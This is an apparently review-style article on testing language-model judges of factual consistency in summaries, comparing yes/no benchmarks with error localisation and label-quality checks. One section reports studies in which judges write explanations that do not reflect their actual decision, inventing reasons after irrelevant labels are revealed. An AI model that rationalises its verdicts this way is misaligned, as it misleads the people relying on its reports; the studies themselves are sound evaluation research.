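# Testing LLM judges of factual consistency in summaries: locating errors versus yes/no labels

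## Factual consistency and how its judges are tested

Automatic summarisation uses software to shorten a document while keeping its main content. The summaries often read well but still contain information that the document contradicts or never mentions. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, generated by four systems of the time, and marked such information in more than 70% of the summaries.

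People can catch these errors by checking a summary against its source, but this is slow, so developers now give much of the work to large language models. A language model prompted or trained for this task is called a judge. Judges also make mistakes, so researchers test them by comparing their output with human annotations of the same summaries. This is called meta-evaluation.

### Consistency and truth

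A summary is factually consistent when its source supports every piece of information in it, whether or not that information is true in the world. Researchers also call such a summary "faithful" or "grounded", and call unsupported information a "hallucination". Maynez and colleagues accept paraphrases as consistent, along with anything a reader can infer from the document. A summary can leave out most of the document and still be consistent.

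An intrinsic error distorts or wrongly combines information from the source, while an extrinsic error adds information that the source does not support. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, illustrate both with a text about a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid and later returned samples to Earth. A summary in which the craft "will return" the samples contains an intrinsic error, because in the text the return has already happened. A summary in which it landed on Bennu contains a false extrinsic error, because the text does not name the asteroid, which was actually Ryugu. Naming Ryugu instead would be factually correct but still an extrinsic error, because theName does not appear in the text.

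Researchers disagree about cases like Ryugu, where the summary adds a true fact that isn't in the source. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, defend such additions. In their example, the article has only "Mr Juncker" and the summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which many readers would welcome. Maynez and colleagues also favour tolerating true additions, but note that the field has no consensus. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, count them as inconsistencies. They argue that whether a fact is true of the world depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of the person deciding, whereas checking a summary against a given text is a better-defined task.

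How much this matters depends on how often additions are true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic errors were false. But when Cao and colleagues examined 800 summaries by BART, a newer model, they found that 441 of the names, dates and numbers added from outside the source were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. The two studies counted different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but true additions are clearly not rare. Human writers often make them too. In the BBC data, the journalists' own summaries failed the source-only check 76.9% of the time, about as often as the machines' did, though Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' summaries to be factual. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people more often add outside context on purpose and language models more often fabricate it, so a source-only check penalises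 people more.

The strict definition still seems better for testing judges, since the annotator and the judge then work from the same evidence. The drawback is that a statement labeled "inconsistent" may still be true, because the label only means that the source doesn't support it.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a source, a summary and an instruction. Here is a small invented case:

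> Source: "The bridge opened in May 2019 after two years of work. It cost 40 million euros. Two workers were hurt during construction."
>
> Summary: "The bridge opened in 2019 after three years of work and cost 40 million euros. Two workers died during construction."

The summary has two intrinsic errors. It gives the length of the work as three years instead of two, and it describes the workers as killed when they were hurt. Omitting "May" is not an error.

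Depending on the instruction, the judge's output may be a yes/no verdict, a score, or a list of errors. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) tried two set-ups. In the direct one, the prompt contains a worked example, the article and the summary, and asks for a faithfulness rating from 1 to 5 with no explanation. In the indirect one, the model writes a question and a short answer from the summary, then answers the same question from the article alone, and the overlap between the two answers becomes the score. For the bridge summary, the answer to "How long did the work take?" would be "three years" from the summary and "two years" from the article. Neither set-up did well with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM 2. Almost all the correlations with human annotation were weak or close to zero, though this result is now mainly of historical interest.

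Judges are compared with gold annotations made by humans, which may be labels, highlighted spans or lists of errors. Early meta-evaluations often checked whether an automatic measure and human annotators gave similar scores to whole summarisation systems. Honovich and colleagues object that such a correlation doesn't show how often the measure is right about individual texts, which matters to someone who wants to filter out bad summaries one at a time. They therefore compare the measure with human annotations on each example.

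### The measures

Suppose a judge lists three errors in the bridge summary: the three years, the missing month and the 40 million euros. Only the first is a real error, and the judge has missed the error about the deaths.

- Precision, the share of reported errors that are real: 1/3 = 0.33.
- Recall, the share of real errors that the judge reports: 1/2 = 0.50.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.33 × 0.50 / (0.33 + 0.50) = 0.40.

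Peisakhovsky and colleagues calculate precision and recall over individual errors. Honovich and colleagues calculate them over whole texts, so their recall is the share of inconsistent texts that a method detects. A judge can have high recall over texts and still miss most of the individual errors, so it helps to check which unit each paper uses before comparing their results.

Yes/no verdicts need different measures, because one answer is often far more common than the other. For example, if a judge passes 76 of 80 consistent summaries and flags 10 of 20 inconsistent ones, its plain accuracy is 86%. A judge that answered "consistent" every time would get 80% on the same summaries.

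- Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent cases and the accuracy on inconsistent ones: (76/80 + 10/20) / 2 = 0.725.
- Cohen's kappa, agreement beyond what chance would produce: (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.51.

The 0.716 is the agreement expected by chance if the judge and annotators assigned labels independently at their usual rates. The judge labels 86% of items "consistent" and the annotators 80%, so chance agreement is 0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.20. The judge that always answers "consistent" gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a kappa of 0. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If two raters each use the same label for 95% of items, they agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is below chance.

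A judge's kappa should also be compared with how well people agree with each other. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) reports such a comparison for meeting summaries. The judge had marked about 79% of facts as supported, so the researchers gave two annotators an even split of supported and unsupported facts to keep a default answer of "supported" from looking like agreement. On faithfulness, the judge's kappas with the two annotators were 0.62 and 0.57, below the agreement between the annotators.

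Other recent figures are higher. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents rather than summaries, five judge models reached kappas between 0.77 and 0.88 on yes/no fact checks. Qwen3.6-Plus scored highest, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.79. The paper describes the yes/no task as largely saturated for frontier judges.

### Four yes/no benchmarks

Nearly all the benchmarks that shaped this field test the yes/no verdict, even where the annotators recorded much more. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) pooled the six largest datasets then available: CoGenSumm, XSumFaith, Polytope, FactCC, SummEval and FRANK. All six contain human-annotated summaries of news articles, but each team annotated slightly differently, so each dataset needed its own rule for reducing its annotations to one label.

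| Dataset | What the annotators recorded | When SummaC counts a summary as consistent | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | Correctness of summaries, for ranking in pairs | Original label, each summary taken singly | 49.8% |
| XSumFaith | Highlighted spans, intrinsic or extrinsic | No span of either kind | 10.2% |
| Polytope | Eight error types, with severity | None of the five accuracy errors | 6.6% |
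| FactCC | A yes/no label | Original label | 85.0% |
| SummEval | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Every annotator gave 5 for consistency | 90.6% |
| FRANK | Seven error types | A majority of annotators found no error | 33.2% |

SummaC's conversion of annotations to yes/no labels discards much of their detail. In XSumFaith, three annotators highlighted the exact words at fault, but SummaC keeps only whether they highlighted anything. Similarly, a summary rated 4 and a summary rated 1 get the same label. Later benchmarks went back to scoring spans.

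The last column shows why Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy. Their best system had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% in 2021. Four years later, Haldar and Hockenmaier measured about 79% for the language model Qwen3-32B in a single run. They also ran each judge three times with identical settings, and its verdicts changed between runs. Agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa), was 0.79 for Qwen3-32B and only 0.33 for Llama 3.1.

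*Thomson* (2026) still uses the CoGenSumm and XSumFaith test sets as yes/no tasks for new models, scored by plain accuracy. Only about one in ten XSumFaith summaries is consistent, so a model that answered "hallucinated" every time would score around 90% on that set.

TRUE, the benchmark of Honovich and colleagues, applied the same approach to other kinds of text as well as summaries. It combines 11 datasets from summarisation, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing, again with one label per text. Where annotators had labelled each sentence, a summary counts as consistent only if all its sentences do. Where they had sorted claims into supported, refuted and "not enough information", TRUE follows the strict definition and treats both refuted and "not enough information" as inconsistent. Honovich and colleagues accepted this loss of detail because most datasets had no finer labels and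 a yes/no label suits the practical job of filtering. They also argued that machine translation had moved to fine-grained annotation only after years of progress had made coarse labels insufficient, and that text generation had not yet reached that point. Their position was reasonable in 2022, but it implies that yes/no labels will become insufficient as text generation improves.

Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which needs no cut-off between "consistent" and "inconsistent". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen consistent text gets a better score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one.

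Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, built AggreFact on top of SummaC. It pools nine datasets, annotated at levels from whole summaries to single words, and reduces all their annotations to yes/no labels. Tang and colleagues dropped CoGenSumm because both summaries in a pair could be consistent or both inconsistent. Under SummaC's rule for Polytope, a summary could count as inconsistent merely for leaving something out. Tang and colleagues instead labelled a summary consistent if Polytope's annotators had found only omissions, additions or duplications, which flipped labels without any change to the human annotation. They also had to settle by hand 100 summaries that carried opposite labels in two datasets. *Averaging Bias* (2026) casts doubt on whether such human labels reflect sentence-level errors at all.

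AggreFact added a split by the age of the summariser. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, error detectors' balanced accuracy was on average roughly ten points lower for the most recent systems than for the oldest. Much of the apparent progress in error detection had come from catching crude mistakes, such as repetition, that newer summarisers no longer made.

*SummEdits* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from scratch rather than pooled from existing datasets. An annotator first checks that a seed summary is well written and consistent with its document. GPT-3.5-turbo then produces many edited versions of the summary, changing three or four words on average. One edit turns a warning that an alliance with the Volscians endangers Rome into a warning that an alliance with the Romans endangers the Volscians. The same annotator, who already knows the document,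 labels each version consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the borderline ones are discarded.

Removing the borderline cases left 6,348 summaries in ten domains, from US bills to Shakespeare, and 37% of them were consistent. Cohen's kappa between annotators averaged 0.82 with the borderline cases and 0.92 without them. The dataset cost about $3,000 in total. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, reached a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people.

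SummEdits keeps the "any inconsistency" rule, under which one error makes the whole summary inconsistent. As the number of different kinds of edit in a summary rose from one to four, the models' average performance rose from 59.2% to 74.1%, because more errors gave a model more chances to find the one it needed to label the summary correctly. Laban and colleagues suggested that their edits could also support an error localisation task, in which a model identifies the edits that make a summary inconsistent. They left others to design the reliable metrics this task would need for comparing a model's answer with the true edits.

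## Correct verdicts that blame the wrong part of a summary

A yes/no benchmark gives a judge credit for calling an inconsistent summary inconsistent, whatever the judge objected to. Suppose two judges read the bridge summary, which gives three years of work instead of two and reports two injuries as deaths. Judge A objects to both errors. Judge B objects only to "2019" because the source has "May 2019", but the year is correct. Both judges answer "inconsistent", which matches the gold label, so they get the same score. If they were scored on individual errors, Judge A would have a precision and recall of 1, and Judge B would have 0 for both.

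An editor who relied on Judge B would change "2019" to "May 2019" and publish a summary that still reports two deaths that never happened. The label doesn't show which error the judge found or how many there are, and it is the same for an extra year of building work as for two invented deaths. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *FaithLens* about existing detectors, which return only a verdict and leave users to look for the error.

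A single yes/no score can also hide large differences in how well a judge detects different kinds of error. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a benchmark of errors in dialogue summaries, GPT-5 did well on missed conversation turns and distorted viewpoints, but every judge struggled with sentences that changed the meaning of what someone had said. Overall summary-level hallucination detection was only about 60–70%.

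### Early evidence from written explanations

In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, an earlier version of the SummEdits paper, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) asked sixteen language models why they objected to summaries and had the answers checked by hand. They used 150 examples from the synthetic part of FactCC, each pairing a news article with a one-sentence summary. Twenty-five of the summaries were correct. The other 125 were split evenly among five types of error: a swapped date, name, number or pronoun, or a negated sentence.

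Annotators then labelled more than 3,600 explanations that the models had given for inconsistent summaries, without knowing which model wrote each one. They marked each explanation as entirely correct, partially correct, missing, unrelated or incorrect. A "partially correct" explanation described a real error but also cited something else as a problem. Cohen's kappa was 0.72 on about 200 explanations with more than one annotation.

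One of their examples concerns Mary Berry, who left a television baking show when it changed channels. The summary calls Berry "he". GPT-4 flagged only the pronoun. Claude v1.3 also flagged the statement that Berry had cited loyalty to the BBC, even though that statement is in the article. Alpaca-13B's explanation was that the article never mentions Berry's announcement about leaving, which is false. All three explanations support the verdict "inconsistent", so all would count as correct on a yes/no test.

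Nine of the sixteen models gave an entirely correct explanation less than 10% of the time. Only Bard, Claude v1.3 and GPT-4 did so more than half the time. Choosing a model by yes/no accuracy can also favor the one that is worse at finding the error. With the simplest prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo had a balanced accuracy of 84.3% and Claude v1.3 had 76.4%, but GPT-3.5-turbo gave only about half as many correct explanations.

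The models also failed in different ways. MPT-7B-Chat and OpenAI's Davinci-003 gave similar shares of correct explanations, 21% and 24%. When Davinci-003 failed, it mostly gave no explanation, while MPT-7B-Chat tended to give a plausible but wrong one. Laban and colleagues preferred no explanation to a plausible false one, which can mislead the reader.

In a second experiment from the same paper, models had to check each of the 125 inconsistent summaries for one type of error, such as swapped dates, and ignore any others. Each type appeared in 25 of the summaries, so a model that flagged everything would have 100% recall and 20% precision. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's recall was between 88% and 100% and its precision between 19.8% and 31.0%, depending on the error type. It could detect that something was wrong, but it hardly distinguished a wrong date from a wrong pronoun.

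The percentages have little bearing on current judges, because these models are more than three years old and the errors came from simple automatic rules. But the method still works, and the gap between the two rankings is a good reason to use it.

### SummExecEdit

*SummExecEdit* (2024) turned this kind of check into a benchmark. Its errors come from "executable edits", in which a language model proposes replacing one stretch of a summary with another and a program makes the replacement. In the bridge example, an edit might replace "two years" with "three years" in a correct summary. The rest of the text stays the same, so the exact location of the error and the correct wording are known. Edited summaries in SummEdits, by contrast, often contain several changes.

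The benchmark has 2,121 inconsistent and 2,120 consistent summaries. One prompt instructs the judge to detect an error and explain it, while another tells the judge that an error has been detected and requests only the explanation. The second prompt is useful because a judge that would otherwise have passed a summary may be able to describe the error when told there is one.

There are three main scores:

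- The detection score measures how well the judge picks out the summaries with an inserted error.
- The explanation score measures how good its explanations are, counting only the errors it detected.
- The joint score is the product of the two, so a judge needs both to do well.

Claude 3 Opus had the best joint score, 0.49. Its detection score was 0.67, which implies an explanation score of about 0.73. A yes/no test would have given it the full 0.67, even though more than a quarter of that credit was for verdicts with a poor explanation.

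The best explainer and the best detector were again different models. A Claude Sonnet model had the highest detection accuracy, 73%, but Claude 3 Opus ranked first when explanations were also scored. However, the joint score doesn't show which half of the task a model is bad at. A judge that scores 0.9 on detection and 0.5 on explanation gets 0.45, and would be a decent filter that gives editors bad advice. A judge with those scores reversed also gets 0.45, but would miss half the errors and describe the rest well. So it makes sense to report the two scores separately, as *SummExecEdit* does.

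*SummExecEdit* distinguishes four kinds of bad explanation. In 45.4% of the bad explanations, the judge blamed an unrelated part of the summary, as Judge B did. This seems worse than a vague explanation, because an editor who acts on it may damage a correct sentence and leave the error in place.

People can't read every explanation in a benchmark of this size, so a language model has to grade them. *SummExecEdit* compared four ways of doing this to find a prompt format that made the grades more reliable. A lenient grader would accept an explanation that merely sounds right, and a strict one might reject a correct explanation that uses different words. Either would change the explanation and joint scores reported above, even if the judge stayed the same.

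The models tested in *SummExecEdit* date from 2023 to early 2025 and are several generations behind the best current ones. Its scores are therefore evidence that a model can detect an error without explaining it correctly, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens now.

### What newer judges point to

Newer judges have done better in tests on related tasks. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted errors in answers to questions by having a language model rewrite source passages to support false claims, for example that attendance at women's basketball games rose by 35% when the original figure was 48%. Other models answered questions from the altered passages. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then judged the answers against the original passages, and had to give the wrong claim and the passage that contradicted it.

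When these judges flagged an error, the passage they cited was one of the altered ones 94.0–98.5% of the time. This is far better than the older results, but the test was easier. A passage can contain many facts, so a judge could cite the right passage and still object to the wrong fact. The planted claim was also central to the answer, whereas an error in a summary may be a minor detail. Even so, judges objecting at random would be unlikely to score this high.

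Selvam and Ghosh also found a problem with treating every unexpected objection as a mistake. They reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim. None was a genuine false alarm. In each case, the judge had found another real error, the label was wrong, or the case was unclear. The same could happen with planted errors in summaries. If the original summary already contained an error, a judge that named it would lose credit even though it was right.

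Pointing to the right place isn't conclusive either. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence. One note in each pair contains a medical error and the other is correct. The model sees each note separately, cites its evidence and says whether there is an error.

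The cited evidence overlapped with the erroneous sentence in 42–87% of the cases analysed, depending on the dataset. But models often flagged the correct note too. A model succeeded on a pair only if it flagged the erroneous note and passed the correct one. Random guessing achieves this on 25% of balanced pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. A model that flagged every note would get none of the pairs right and still have an F1 of 0.67.

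This is harder than checking a summary, because the model has no source text and must rely on medical knowledge. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones. Still, the design would transfer easily to summaries. If a judge objects to "three years" in the bridge summary, testers should also give it a version with "two years". If it objects to that as well, it is objecting to durations in general and hasn't compared this one with the source.

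*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) combines both checks in one test. Judges look for answers that cite an outdated internet standard. A judge must choose a reason from a fixed list, and it gets credit only for choosing the reason that a newer document has replaced the cited one. Calling the citation a "content error" earns no credit, because that detects a problem without identifying it. Each outdated citation also has a control, which is the same answer with the question dated before the replacement existed.

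In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date in the question, so it would have scored very well on a test containing only outdated citations. The four judges in the main experiment, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed nearly all the controls. They did less well on older documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced. When they had both texts but no record of replacements, every such document they wrongly flagged had a title nearly identical to the newer one's. Shah and colleagues suspect that the judges treated the similar titles as evidence of replacement. If so, even strong judges that state the right reason may be relying partly on a cue that is only correlated with it.

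### Explanations written to fit a verdict

These tests all rely on what the judge writes, and a judge may write a reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this rationalisation and test for it by changing irrelevant labels while leaving the texts unchanged.

The researchers built a dataset of 1,000 summaries. In most experiments, the judge compared two paraphrases with the same meaning, both written by the same language model. In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels. In others, the researchers labeled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of traditional software. They also swapped the labels, tried impressive but meaningless badges, and sometimes revealed the "true" labels after the judge had decided. Since the texts never changed, any change in the verdict or the explanation had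 to come from the labels. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

When Tapwal and colleagues revealed the true labels, the judges given an ordinary prompt changed their verdict in 76–85% of cases. They also rewrote their explanations when the verdict stayed the same, with an average change of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

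That last figure is questionable. The scale is half of one minus the cosine similarity of the two explanations, so 0.75 corresponds to a similarity of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two short texts about the same summaries. The researchers got a more believable result when they padded one summary with redundant text, which changed the explanations by 0.14–0.18 with the ordinary prompt.

The proposed remedy is to make the judge collect its evidence first. The judge writes notes on each summary with quoted passages, can't edit them afterwards, and bases its scores and verdict on the notes alone. This cut the share of verdicts that changed after the reveal to 5–22%. In the padding experiment, the explanations changed by only 0.08–0.11 with this method, whereas telling the judge to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the change to 0.22–0.28.

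Part of the improvement comes from the judge declaring more ties. With the evidence-first prompt, it called 82–94% of the equivalent pairs equal in the blind condition, and with the ordinary prompt almost none. A tie is the right answer for two summaries with the same content, so the ordinary prompt left the judges defending a preference that had no good reason behind it, which encourages them to invent one. A judge of factual consistency can point to a real error when the summary contains one. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, and their judges are small models by current standards. The study is good evidence that judges can invent reasons to support a verdict, but it doesn't show how often they do so when checking a summary against its source.

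The true cause of the verdict may not matter much to an editor. Given the explanation that the workers were hurt and not killed, the editor can check it against the source and correct the summary. A test that compares the reported errors with the real ones measures this usefulness directly, even if the explanation doesn't accurately describe the model's reasoning.

Detecting these verdicts requires comparing the judge's explanation with the actual error, though there are weaker substitutes. Si and colleagues trained the FaithLens model to explain its verdicts by rewarding explanations that led a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, to the correct label. This avoids human grading, but Judge B's complaint about "2019" could also lead a weaker model to answer "inconsistent", and the complaint would then earn the full reward. FaithLens checks one claim at a time, which leaves less room for such mistakes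 than checking a whole summary would.

### When a yes/no label is enough

Laban and colleagues deliberately chose yes/no labels for SummEdits, for good reasons. Such labels work for models whether or not they can write an explanation. Older systems need little adaptation, and well-understood measures such as balanced accuracy already exist.

They also found yes/no labels easier to interpret than ratings from 1 to 5. In DialSummEval, a set of dialogue summaries with such ratings, one model labeled 90.2% of the summaries with an average rating of about 3 as consistent, while another labeled only 9.8% of them as consistent. Evidently, a middle rating doesn't show whether a summary contains an error. This is a problem with ratings but not with lists of errors, which are at least as easy to interpret as yes/no labels.

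How much money yes/no labels save depends on how the benchmark is built. Laban and colleagues estimated that adding a domain to SummEdits cost about $300, compared with $6,000 for annotation in the style of FRANK, where each summary took half an hour. Most of that saving comes from annotating small edits, which also record where each change is. *SummExecEdit* used these records to test explanations, so a benchmark built from edits can include the location of its errors at little extra cost. Yes/no labels save much more on summaries that nobody has edited, where someone would otherwise have to find and describe every error by hand.

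Yes/no labels are easiest to justify when the only decision is whether to keep or discard a whole summary. Suppose a news site generates several summaries of each article and publishes one that passes. If a summary contains an error, discarding it is right even if the judge objected to the wrong words. Bad reasons then do harm mainly when they lead the judge to reject good summaries, which a yes/no test can measure if it includes enough consistent summaries. Judge B, for example, would also reject a correct bridge summary that said "2019", which would lower its accuracy on consistent summaries.

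The test summaries also need to resemble the ones the judge will screen, since the right verdict is easier to reach when a summary has several errors. In the FINAL benchmark of Peisakhovsky and colleagues, about 45% of the summaries have more than one error. If a judge found each error half the time and its misses were independent, it would flag 75% of summaries with two errors but 50% of those with one. Its yes/no score would therefore fall as summarisers improved, even though the judge hadn't changed.

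Yes/no labels are not enough for someone who wants to repair a summary instead of discarding it. They are also a poor basis for comparing two summarisers that both make mistakes in most summaries, since one may make a single small error where the other fabricates half the text. A publisher who can tolerate a wrong duration but not a false report of a death also needs to know which of these errors the judge has found.

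## Checking whole-summary labels before relying on them

A whole-summary label is useful for testing a judge only if it is correct. Most yes/no benchmarks, including TRUE and SummEdits, are based on the strict rule that one inconsistent sentence makes the whole summary inconsistent. If a consistent sentence counts as 1 and an inconsistent one as 0, the summary's label is the minimum of its sentence labels.

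An annotator who goes by general impression may apply something closer to the mean of the sentence labels than the minimum. Suppose a summary has three sentences and the second contains an error. The sentence labels are 1, 0 and 1, so the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. Under the strict rule, the summary is inconsistent, but an annotator who finds it mostly right may pass it. A judge that correctly reports the error would then score lower on this summary than one that misses it.

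### Testing whether annotators average

*Averaging Bias*, published in August 2026, tests for this habit on four benchmarks. It gets the missing sentence labels from five open-weight judges: Qwen3 in three sizes (4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each judge received the source with one summary sentence at a time and answered 0 or 1. The researchers then calculated the minimum and mean of each summary's sentence labels and measured how well each correlated with the human label.

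If a judge made no mistakes and the annotators followed the strict rule, the minimum would match every label and have a correlation of 1, while the mean would have a lower correlation. So if the mean's correlation is at least as high as the minimum's, either the annotators broke the rule or the judge made too many mistakes.

The gap can be small even in this ideal case. If every summary has M sentences, and each is consistent with probability p independently of the others, the squared correlation between the mean and a strict label is

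M·p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1)).

With three sentences and p = 0.9, this is 2.43/2.71, which gives a correlation of 0.95. The test therefore has to distinguish a correlation of 1 from one of 0.95 even without judge errors, which make the difference harder to detect.

The table shows the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge, and how many of the five judges had a higher correlation for the mean.

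| Benchmark | Summaries | Minimum | Mean | Judges with a higher correlation for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news) | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other (mostly answers to questions) | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm (mostly long documents) | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval (news) | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.09 in the first three rows and 0.01 in the last, so only the HaluEval gap is clearly larger than the noise.

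The researchers also simulated annotators to see how common averaging could be while the gap stayed small. The simulated annotators passed some summaries if at least half of the sentences were consistent, and applied the strict rule to the rest. With an error-free judge and 60% of the AggreFact-CNN labels following the lenient rule, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher. On DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal when 40% of the labels were lenient. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that labels are sound, and it is a poor measure of how common averaging is.

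The clearest result, on HaluEval, has little to do with annotators, because nobody judged the summaries to label them. HaluEval treated 10,000 published reference summaries as consistent and used ChatGPT to write 10,000 inconsistent ones. Some of the references contain leftovers from web pages, such as links to other articles. One stray sentence like this brings the minimum sentence score to 0 but leaves the mean high, which would favour the mean without anyone averaging anything.

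Some labels in the other benchmarks also come from more specific judgments than an overall impression. In CLIFF, which supplies 300 of the AggreFact-CNN summaries, annotators marked individual words, and a summary with even one marked error was labeled inconsistent. If such a summary is wrongly labeled "consistent", the annotators overlooked the error or didn't regard it as one.

### How judge errors distort the minimum

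A judge's false alarms can also produce a low correlation for the minimum, because a single one brings the minimum to 0. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of consistent sentences and its mistakes are independent. It passes all eight sentences of an error-free summary with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so it rejects the summary 57% of the time, while the mean falls only from 1 to 0.9 on average. Eight sentences is a realistic length, since DiverSumm summaries have about 8.5. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* told judges to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt, which probably led to more false alarms.

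For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how often a judge could mislabel sentences before the mean would match the minimum even if annotators were strict. This threshold was 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On DiverSumm and HaluEval, no error rate below 50% would be enough. An annotator then labelled the sentences of 25 random summaries from each benchmark without seeing the judges' output. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B on 16–29%, with every estimate below the threshold for its benchmark.

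This is a good answer in principle, since the threshold allows for false alarms adding up over a summary, though it assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. The bigger problem is that the samples are small. On AggreFact-CNN, the estimate for Qwen3-32B was 12.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 22%. All five judges' intervals on this dataset extend past the 17.5% threshold, although the paper describes them as below it.

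AggreFact-Other is even less reliable. The annotator marked 54% of its sampled sentences as unclear or fragments, which left 28 usable ones. For two of the five judges, the maximum of the sentence labels also correlated better with the human label than the mean did. Taking the maximum means passing a summary if even one sentence is consistent, which no sensible annotator would do, so this pattern looks more like the result of judge error or badly split sentences than of how people label summaries.

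### Reading the summaries that people had passed

The manual review in *Averaging Bias* is better evidence that labels are wrong. The researchers looked for summaries labelled consistent in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled consistent on AggreFact-CNN, 40% on AggreFact-Other, 7% on DiverSumm and 14% on HaluEval. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them per benchmark, checking each sentence that all five judges had flagged.

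| Benchmark | Summaries reviewed | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 13 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 25 | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 6 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 25 | 24 of 27 (89%) |

In one summary labeled "consistent", Barcelona were six points clear, but in the source the team's manager was six games away from the title. Other confirmed cases were harmless boilerplate, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news.

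The 77% on AggreFact-CNN applies only to the 2% of passed summaries that all five judges objected to, so it doesn't mean that most "consistent" labels are wrong. The share of wrong labels could still be well above 2%, because the review excluded any error that even one judge missed. The DiverSumm figure is based on ten sentences, so its 95% interval is roughly 19% to 81%. The annotator was also one of the researchers and labeled only the flagged sentences, so they could easily tell which ones were under suspicion.

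The researchers repeated the exercise within sentences, using two datasets with human labels for each sentence. They split every sentence into atomic facts, about five on average, and had the judges check each one. The mean again correlated better with the human label for all five judges on both datasets. But when an annotator checked 20 sentences that people had passed and all five judges had faulted, only nine contained a real error, so agreement among five judges is not enough to overturn a human label.

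None of this distinguishes annotators who forgive an error from those who never notice it. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) gives good reason to think that annotators often miss errors. Three annotators labelled every sentence in 96 summaries of short stories, which left little room for accurate sentences to offset an error. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.85, but they still passed a summary in which a narrator "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day", though the story's narrator lures a woman home to kill her. Experts weren't reliable either. When three of the researchers labelled the summaries themselves, they passed 11 of the 35 that the annotators had found unfaithful.

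Subbiah and colleagues also found that the share of summaries passed varied widely with who annotated them. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, passed 97% of the summaries. Freelancers from Upwork passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45%.

### Long summaries

Strict labels become less informative as summaries get longer, because a long summary is more likely to contain at least one error. In *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, Zhong and Litman (2025) compared eleven automatic checkers on four long-document datasets: parts of DiverSumm, LongEval and UniSumEval, and a set by Ramprasad and colleagues. The checkers included prompted models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and smaller models trained for fact-checking. Zhong and Litman tested each checker against the strict yes/no label and against a continuous score, the share of sentences or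 clauses that annotators had found consistent.

On UniSumEval, the yes/no test barely separated the checkers. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 50%, the same as guessing, to 58%, while their correlations with the continuous score ranged from 0.05 to 0.54. Gemini had the highest correlation but a balanced accuracy of only 52%.

Part of this contrast comes from mixing the two rules. The human label for a summary was the minimum of its sentence labels, but Zhong and Litman produced each checker's verdict by averaging its sentence scores and applying a cut-off of 0.5. If a checker correctly found the one error in a ten-sentence summary, its average would be 0.9 and its verdict would be "consistent", which would count as a mistake. On individual sentences, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

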